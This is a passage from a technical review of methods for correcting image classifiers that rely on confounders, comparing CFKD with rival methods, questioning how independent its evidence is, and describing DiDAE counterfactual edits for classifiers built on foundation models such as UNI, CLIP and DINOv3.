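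The researchers found clear cases of poor selection. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, an early layer scored best on the validation images, but a middle layer did best on the test images. On the follicles, they chose a version of P-ClArC with a test AGA of 76.6%, although a version that differed only in how it computed the direction would have reached 81.1%. When RR-ClArC used SpRAy's labels on CelebA Smiling, one of the 20 candidates with the highest validation scores would have done about as well as the version with true labels, but a much worse candidate had the top validation score.

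CFKD largely avoided this problem because it used default settings in most cases. Only the number of retraining passes was tuned, using feedback accuracy, which does not depend on the few minority images. The table therefore compares each method together with its selection procedure, and the best possible version of RR-ClArC may score closer to CFKD than the published version does.

#### Rivals and conditions left out

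All four methods compared with CFKD in the 2026 study need group labels, so the study does not compare CFKD with methods that share its main advantage. An obvious candidate is Just Train Twice, which trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong, treating them as likely exceptions. It uses group labels only to choose its settings. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it reached a WGA of 81.1% on the full CelebA hair-colour data, against 88.9% for Group DRO. It might do badly with eight exceptions per group, particularly if the first network memorises them, but this has not been tested.

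Delzer and Bender deliberately kept exceptions scarce to imitate medical datasets. Earlier work had already shown that DFR and Group DRO do well with hundreds of labelled exceptions. Delzer and Bender's results therefore apply to small datasets with a strong link between confounder and label. In the October 2025 experiments with more images, DFR and RR-ClArC, like the uncorrected classifier, improved faster than CFKD but did not overtake it. Neither study ran CFKD on the full CelebA data or on Waterbirds, where the other methods have their best results.

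Delzer and Bender trained only one student per setting and used a single network architecture. They advise readers to treat the results as signs of practical trends rather than a definitive ranking.

### Computing cost

CFKD was the most expensive method in the 2026 study, but Delzer and Bender give no running time for it. Their figures for the rivals show how low the bar is:

| Method | Retraining in the 2026 study | Other costs |
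|---|---|---|
| DFR | A few passes over 32 images (372 for the follicles) | No additional settings to search |
| P-ClArC | At most 25 passes, usually one to two minutes | Seconds to find the direction; a search over settings |
| RR-ClArC | Over 200 passes in some cases, each 10% to 100% slower than normal | A large search, with λ between 0.1 and 10 million |
| Group DRO | Several hundred passes, sometimes over 1,000; at most two hours | A short search |
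| CFKD | At most 20 passes over the enlarged data, last layer only | A diffusion model, an oracle, a surrogate network and about 4,000 edits |

Nearly all of the work in CFKD comes before the retraining. If SCE runs at roughly the speed measured for ACE, whose diffusion filter it shares, 4,000 edits would take about 37 hours on one high-end GPU. A faster explainer would shorten that time.

The methods also differ in how much human time they need. At ten seconds per image, a person who knows the confounder could label 1,000 images in under three hours, while judging 4,000 edits would take about 11 hours. It therefore makes sense to try P-ClArC or RR-ClArC first when the confounder is known and easy to see. CFKD is more attractive when nobody knows the confounder, or when the training data contain no exceptions and the other methods cannot run.

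### How independent the evidence is

Delzer and Bender call their work a reproducibility study, but both also co-wrote the October 2025 paper on CFKD. The two papers share five settings. In all five, their scores for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC agree to the last decimal, while some scores for other methods differ. The table shows AGA in percent, with an arrow from the 2025 score to the 2026 score where they differ. DiffAug appears only in the 2025 paper.

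| Dataset | Uncorrected | DiffAug | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 78.6 → 79.6 | 94.5 |
| CelebA Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 53.0 → 57.5 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| CelebA Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 → 73.1 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 71.9 → 63.2 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 → 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.3 → 82.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The CFKD results in the two papers most likely come from the same runs, because the scores are identical on five datasets and retrained networks would almost never reproduce them exactly. The later paper therefore does not count as a second confirmation of these results. It adds the four asymmetric settings, the WGA scores, the tests with SpRAy's labels and a much fuller account of what went wrong.

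The 2025 and 2026 DFR scores differ by 4 to 9 points on four of the datasets, in both directions, but their averages over all five are almost the same (65.6% and 65.7%). This looks more like variation between runs or settings than a consistently better implementation. The variation affects how large CFKD's advantage appears. On CelebA Blond, CFKD led the best rival by 1.6 points in 2025 and by 4.6 points in 2026, although its own score had not changed. The 2025 paper's claim that CFKD wins by a wide margin on every dataset except Camelyon17 is too strong for CelebA Blond.

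The two scores for the uncorrected follicle classifier are harder to reconcile. Four methods have identical corrected scores in both papers, so both papers presumably started from the same student. At least one of the two baseline scores must then come from a different measurement or contain an error. CFKD closes 53% of the distance to a perfect AGA with the 2025 baseline and 41% with the 2026 baseline.

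Other papers have extended CFKD to new data and explainers. Hackstein and Bender applied it to rare classes, Zeid and Bender used it with SCE-lite-HQ, and Bender and Marco Morik used it in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026). The October 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues applies it with a new explainer. Bender is an author of all these papers, and there appears to be no published replication by a separate group. The Berlin researchers have released their code and the follicle images, so another group could attempt one.

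## Correcting classifiers built on foundation models

Most of the students described so far were small networks trained from random weights on about 1,000 images. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on millions of images, and adapt it to a particular task. The initial training, called pretraining, usually needs no class labels. For example, SimCLR learns to give two crops of the same image similar representations, and CLIP learns to match images with texts.

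The result is an encoder Φ that turns an image x into a list of numbers z = Φ(x), its representation. The simplest way to build a classifier is to freeze the encoder and train one linear layer, called a linear readout or probe, on z. According to the 2026 review *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, adapting a foundation model takes far fewer labelled examples than training a new network.

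### Why pretraining does not remove confounders

Pretraining without labels cannot link a confounder to a class, but it also doesn't train the network to discard features that will be confounders in a later task, and it may even strengthen them. For example, CLIP represents lettering prominently because lettering helps match a picture with a text. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on CLIP to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they inserted a logo into every picture.

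Pretraining can also suppress the causal feature. In pictures containing both a fish and a person, SimCLR and a similar model responded to the person and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the cropping used in pretraining, because a person in the middle of the picture is enough to match two crops. A classifier built on such a model to tell fish species apart then has little to use besides the person.

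A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, reached a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it gave false alarms on 40% of the X-rays without COVID-19 from one of its two data sources. PubMedCLIP had represented COVID-19 images as similar partly because of text printed on them.

Pathology models have the same problem with hospitals. In June 2026, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD reported on a study of 20 such models that its researchers had helped conduct. From the models' representations, the researchers could identify the hospital a slide came from with 88% to 98% accuracy. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness in the same study.

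A classifier may ignore some of the information in a representation. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens by training classifiers on representations from six pathology models, using four datasets that each had slides from two hospitals. They gradually increased the correlation between diagnosis and hospital in the training data, from none to perfect, and always tested on slides where the two were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell as the correlation grew, though classifiers built on two models pretrained on images with text lost little accuracy on one of the breast cancer datasets.

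More encouragingly, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas, found several models fairly robust to changes in stain and scanner, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. The two findings are compatible because a classifier may perform well on slides with an unfamiliar stain and still rely on the stain when the training labels correlate with it.

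### The test on UNI

*Tumor Bud Classification in Colorectal Cancer Using Attention-Based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* describes UNI as a pathology model pretrained on over 100 million images from more than 100,000 slides. In October 2025, Bender and colleagues applied CFKD and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) to classifiers built on UNI, using 1,000 Camelyon17 images with ρ = 0.96. The table shows average group accuracy (AGA) in percent, with the Gain calculated from it in the last column.

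| Classifier | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD | Gain with CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from random weights | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 | 52% |
| Linear readout on frozen UNI | 70.6 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 16% |
| UNI fine-tuned on the task | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 8% |

Before any correction, using UNI improves performance by about 15 points, presumably because its representation already makes tumours easy to recognise. Fine-tuning the whole network loses some of that gain, probably because 98% of the images follow the link and training on them makes the network rely more on the hospital.

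CFKD improves all three classifiers, but the small network ends up scoring higher than both versions of UNI, and it is unclear why. Perhaps a linear layer cannot separate stain from tumour in UNI's features. CFKD's lead over DFR on the linear readout is only 1.6 points. DFR's score on Camelyon17 changed by much more than that between the two comparison studies, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

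### Editing the representation instead of the pixels

SCE, the explainer used for most of CFKD's results, is slow and does not suit these classifiers well. It needs a smooth surrogate of the student, trained from random weights. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* calls SCE incompatible with linear readouts for this reason, although the UNI test appears to have used SCE.

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues published the full version of an alternative, Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE). It makes its edits in the foundation model's representation, with the help of a dictionary, a list of directions v₁, v₂, … that ideally each correspond to one concept, such as hair colour. Each representation is approximately the average representation plus a weighted sum of these directions, and the weights c₁, c₂, … are the image's coefficients. An edit takes four steps:

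1. Encode the image as z = Φ(x), and compute the noise from which the decoder would reproduce x.
2. Read off the coefficients.
3. Move one coefficient c_k to a new value c′_k, which changes the representation to z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) v_k.
4. Decode z′ with the noise from step 1.

The decoder is a diffusion model trained to generate an image from its representation while the encoder stays frozen. A representation leaves out much of the image, such as the exact pose, layout and texture. The stored noise supplies these details, so the result is an altered version of the same picture. If z does not change, the decoder returns the original almost exactly.

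The new value c′_k is the highest or lowest that the coefficient takes in a set of validation images. To choose between the two, DiDAE approximates the student by a linear function of the representation, P(z) = w·z + b, whose sign gives the class. Suppose a coefficient is 1.2 and ranges from −2 to 3, P(z) is 1.6, and w·v_k is 0.8. Lowering the coefficient to −2 reduces P by 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56, to −0.96, so the class predicted by the linear approximation changes.

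The researchers also tried changing the coefficient by a fixed proportion of its value. Small changes barely altered the CelebA photographs, and large ones produced unrealistic faces. Using the observed range avoids both problems, but it limits only one coefficient at a time, so no real image may have the new value in combination with the image's other coefficients.

### Three kinds of dictionary

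If people have annotated the images with the relevant concepts, the method known as orthogonal Procrustes can align directions with them. Let each row of Z be an image's representation minus the average, and each row of S its annotations. The directions, as columns of Ω, are those that minimise

‖ZΩ − S‖² subject to ΩᵀΩ = I.

The constraint keeps the directions at right angles to each other. The solution can be computed directly as Ω = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition (SVD) of ZᵀS.

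An SVD of Z itself requires no annotations and gives the directions along which the representations vary most. On Square, it found one direction for the brightness of the square and one for the background, but the other two mixed horizontal and vertical position. Variance alone doesn't determine which pair of axes to use, because a rotated pair describes the position equally well. The mixing did little harm to CFKD, whose Gain was 78.2% with the SVD dictionary and 79.2% with Procrustes.

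Both methods give at most as many directions as z has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder, the third option, learns a larger dictionary of directions and represents each image with only a few of them. It minimises ‖Z − CΩᵀ‖², where C contains the coefficients, of which at most K are nonzero for each image. Bender and colleagues tested one on synthetic images, each showing about four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. Setting one coefficient to zero removed the corresponding number from the image but left the others.

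The kind of dictionary determines how much the user has to know. The main CelebA Blond results use a Procrustes dictionary with only two directions, fitted to the annotations "blond hair" and "male". The confounder was therefore one of the explainer's two options from the start, whereas SCE had to find it.

### Speed and Gain compared with SCE

Bender and colleagues measured speed on one high-end graphics processor. Ranges in the table are standard deviations over four runs. SCE was too slow to repeat on CelebA.

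| Dataset | Explainer | Counterfactuals per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | SCE | 0.02 | 90.6% ± 1.0 |
| Square | DiDAE | 47.8 | 77.0% ± 2.2 |
| CelebA Blond | SCE | 0.02 | 23.4% |
| CelebA Blond | DiDAE | 14.3 | 35.5% ± 2.3 |

At these rates, 1,000 counterfactuals for Square take SCE about 14 hours and DiDAE 21 seconds. SCE computes gradients through a diffusion model hundreds of times per image. DiDAE calculates the edit from a formula, then uses one pass to find the noise and one to decode. It can reuse the noise for every direction. The advantage shrinks with a heavier decoder, as on Camelyon17, where DiDAE makes 0.35 counterfactuals per second, about 17 times SCE's rate.

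SCE has the higher Gain on Square, where the two features occupy separate pixels and its masks work well. In CelebA Blond, hair colour and sex overlap in the image, which favours a method that separates them in the representation. Bender and colleagues count this dataset as a clear win for DiDAE, but DiDAE's dictionary was fitted to the confounder, so part of its lead may come from this extra information.

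The lead also depends on how DiDAE computes the noise. The main results use a procedure that stores a noise map for every step and reproduces the original image exactly. An older procedure, DDIM inversion, loses some detail. In a single run of each, DDIM inversion raised the Gain on Square from 79.2% to 88.6%, close to SCE's, but lowered it on CelebA Blond from 32.7% to 21.3%, slightly below SCE's. The choice of procedure can therefore affect the Gain about as much as the choice between the two explainers.

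Some of the quality measures also favour DiDAE on CelebA because they use an oracle encoder that the researchers trained on the same annotations as the dictionary. This encoder describes each image by how blond and how male the person looks. Edits along the dictionary's directions therefore tend to score as sparse and diverse. DiDAE's diversity of 71.8%, against 22.8% for SCE, is probably too high. Bender and colleagues acknowledge the problem but found no independent encoder that was reliable enough. Gain is unaffected because it does not use this encoder.

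### One verdict per direction

If a person judges every edit separately, two directions, three students and 500 edits per direction for each student require 2 × 3 × 500 = 3,000 verdicts. DiDAE records which direction produced each edit, and the directions are the same for every student. The teacher can therefore look at a page of before-and-after pairs for each direction and judge the whole direction as true, false or unrealistic, which reduces the 3,000 verdicts to two.

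| Teacher | Gain on Square | Gain on CelebA Blond |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, one verdict per image | 79.2% | 32.7% |
| Person, one verdict per direction | 80.1% | 20.9% |

On Square, using the teacher that gives one verdict per direction causes no measurable loss, since a difference of one point is well within the variation between runs. On CelebA Blond, it reduces the Gain by about a third. Bender and colleagues attribute this to the directions being less cleanly separated there. If the direction for "male" also darkens the hair in some pictures, a verdict of "false" on that direction gives all its edits their original labels, including those that turned a blond person dark-haired.

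The researchers judged each direction themselves for one teacher, while a neural network judged each image for the other. Part of the loss on CelebA could come from this change of judge, although the researchers state that the two teachers differ only in how finely they judge.

### Finding the directions that a classifier uses

The method described so far works best with a short dictionary whose directions people understand. For ordinary photographs, Bender and colleagues used a public sparse dictionary for CLIP with 6,144 directions. People usually interpret such a direction by looking at the images with the highest coefficients for it, but this does not show whether a particular classifier depends on the direction.

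DiDAE can rank the directions by their effect on the classifier. It first fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's score y_i for each image from the image's similarity a_i to every direction, by minimising

(1/N) Σ_i (β·a_i + b − y_i)² + λ Σ_k |β_k|.

The second term penalises every weight β_k that is not zero, so only a few directions remain as candidates. DiDAE then tests each candidate on every image in three stages:

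- The edit must be large enough to change the answer of the linear formula, which is called a latent flip.
- DiDAE decodes the edited image and gives it to the real classifier. If the classifier's answer changes too, this is an ambient flip.
- The encoder processes the new image again. If the coefficient has moved in the intended direction, the flip is verified.

The number of verified flips determines the ranking of directions, which can differ considerably from their order by latent flips. In a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats, a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" had 309 latent flips, the second most, but only 4 of them passed every stage. A direction for jets of water had 444 latent flips, 109 ambient flips and 92 verified flips.

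Verification shows only that the coefficient moved and the classifier's prediction changed. Other things in the picture may have changed as well. Verification also doesn't make a direction understandable. Several directions that passed had automatically generated names that were too unclear to act on.

Two tests had a known confounder. In one, which used synthetic images of numbers, the task was to detect the number 128, and the number 713 usually appeared with it. The directions for these two numbers ranked first and second, and all others scored zero. CFKD then raised AGA from 74% to 87%.

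The other test used NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different surroundings, and the classifier had to tell crocodiles from lizards. Changing a single coefficient often did not change the classifier's answer, so the researchers changed two at once, lowering one and raising another. The two highest-ranked pairs changed the animal, and the next three changed the surroundings, for instance by replacing the rocks behind a lizard with grass. CFKD raised AGA from 57% to 64%, a Gain of 16.3%. In earlier experiments, RR-ClArC, the best of the methods that use group labels, had reached a Gain of 10.7%.

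### A planted water jet and an unexpected railway track

Bender and colleagues also applied the ranking to two pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers were linear readouts on DINOv3, another foundation model, but the dictionary was for CLIP. A user can therefore examine a classifier built on one model with a ready-made dictionary and decoder for another.

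Fireboats often spray water in photographs, and earlier work had identified the water jet as a shortcut. But a classifier trained on all the fireboat and lifeboat images was at least 99.6% accurate, so there was almost nothing to correct. The researchers therefore strengthened the confounder by keeping a fireboat image for training only if the dictionary's water-jet direction was active in it, and a lifeboat image only if the direction was not active. This left 1,406 training images. They kept the validation and test images unchanged.

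The water jet direction ranked first. This only tested the method, because the researchers had already used that direction to select the images. The first author, acting as teacher, marked it and two other directions as confounders. CFKD then raised AGA from 95.5% to 98.1%. As one would expect, most of the improvement was on pictures without a jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. On pictures with a jet, it rose from 98.8% to 99.3%.

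The training set had no exceptions when judged by the water-jet direction, yet the uncorrected classifier had an AGA of 95.5%. By comparison, a student trained on Square with a few exceptions scored 51.1%. DINOv3 evidently makes the boats themselves easy to tell apart, so its readout relied much less on the confounder.

The second pair of classes, freight cars and passenger cars, had no planted confounder. The highest-ranked direction, "bin", changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason to change the label. Rail tracks ranked second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. Graffiti on freight cars was a known shortcut, but the tracks were a new one. The edits showed that "tracks" meant a view straight down a receding track, often with no car in the picture, rather than rails in general. The classifier labelled such an empty track a freight car.

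One round of CFKD on this direction raised AGA from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6%. Very few errors lie behind these figures. Among the test pictures with tracks, the uncorrected classifier got one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars wrong. Correcting that one freight car would raise AGA by

100 / (28 × 4) ≈ 0.9 points,

which is more than the whole improvement. A reliance on tracks could not even explain this error, since tracks make "freight car" the more likely answer. The verified flips are therefore much better evidence for the shortcut than the change in accuracy is for the repair.

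The edits are also less precise than those of faces or squares. Many redraw the whole scene instead of just adding rails. If a passenger car disappears and leaves an empty track, the picture's original label is no longer correct. A single verdict of "false" on the direction would still add the picture to the training data labeled as a passenger car, unless the check for unrealistic images removed it first.

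Bender and colleagues suspect that the variety of images in ImageNet is responsible, but they have not tested this. Faces resemble each other, so a straight path through the representation leads from one realistic face to another. Pictures of trains come in many unrelated kinds, and the decoder may have to jump between them.

### Removing a direction instead of retraining on images

If a dictionary contains a direction for the confounder, it may seem simpler to delete it. Projection does this by setting the coefficient to zero in every representation, z′ = z − c_k v_k, and then training a new linear readout. It needs no decoder and no edited images. Bender and colleagues compared it with CFKD on readouts of the same frozen encoders:

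| Correction | Gain on Square | Gain on CelebA Blond |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 53.4% | 22.6% |
| CFKD with DiDAE | 84.7% | 70.6% |

They attribute this to a foundation model storing the same concept in several directions. Imagine a representation (b, b, s) in which the background's brightness b appears twice and the square's brightness s once. Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, b, s), and the new readout can still learn to use b. If the decoder instead produces a picture with a different background brightness, encoding that picture changes both copies of b. A readout trained on such pictures with their original labels learns to ignore both.

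*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* gives a second reason. If the direction also carries part of the causal feature, projection deletes that part too, as in the earlier example of P-ClArC and the smile. CFKD keeps all the information in the original images. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not distinguish between them. Deleting several background directions, until a new readout can no longer detect the background, would show how much of the gap comes from the extra copies.

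CFKD's Gain was also much higher on the CelebA readout than on a ResNet-18, where it was 32.7% in the same run. The readout is the most favourable case because it uses the same representation in which DiDAE makes its edits. Bender and colleagues consider the ResNet-18 the more realistic test because it is not tied to the encoder used for editing.

ComBat, another method that corrects representations directly, has also had poor results. It estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the representations, then reverses these effects. Carretero and colleagues averaged each classifier's accuracy over all strengths of the link between hospital and diagnosis. ComBat lowered this average in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and classifier. They suggest that it sometimes removes information that the diagnosis depends on.

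Correcting the foundation model itself would affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrains ten pathology models to make them less sensitive to which hospital an image came from. Bender and colleagues propose using DiDAE in a similar way, by fine-tuning the encoder itself on before-and-after pairs that a teacher has judged.
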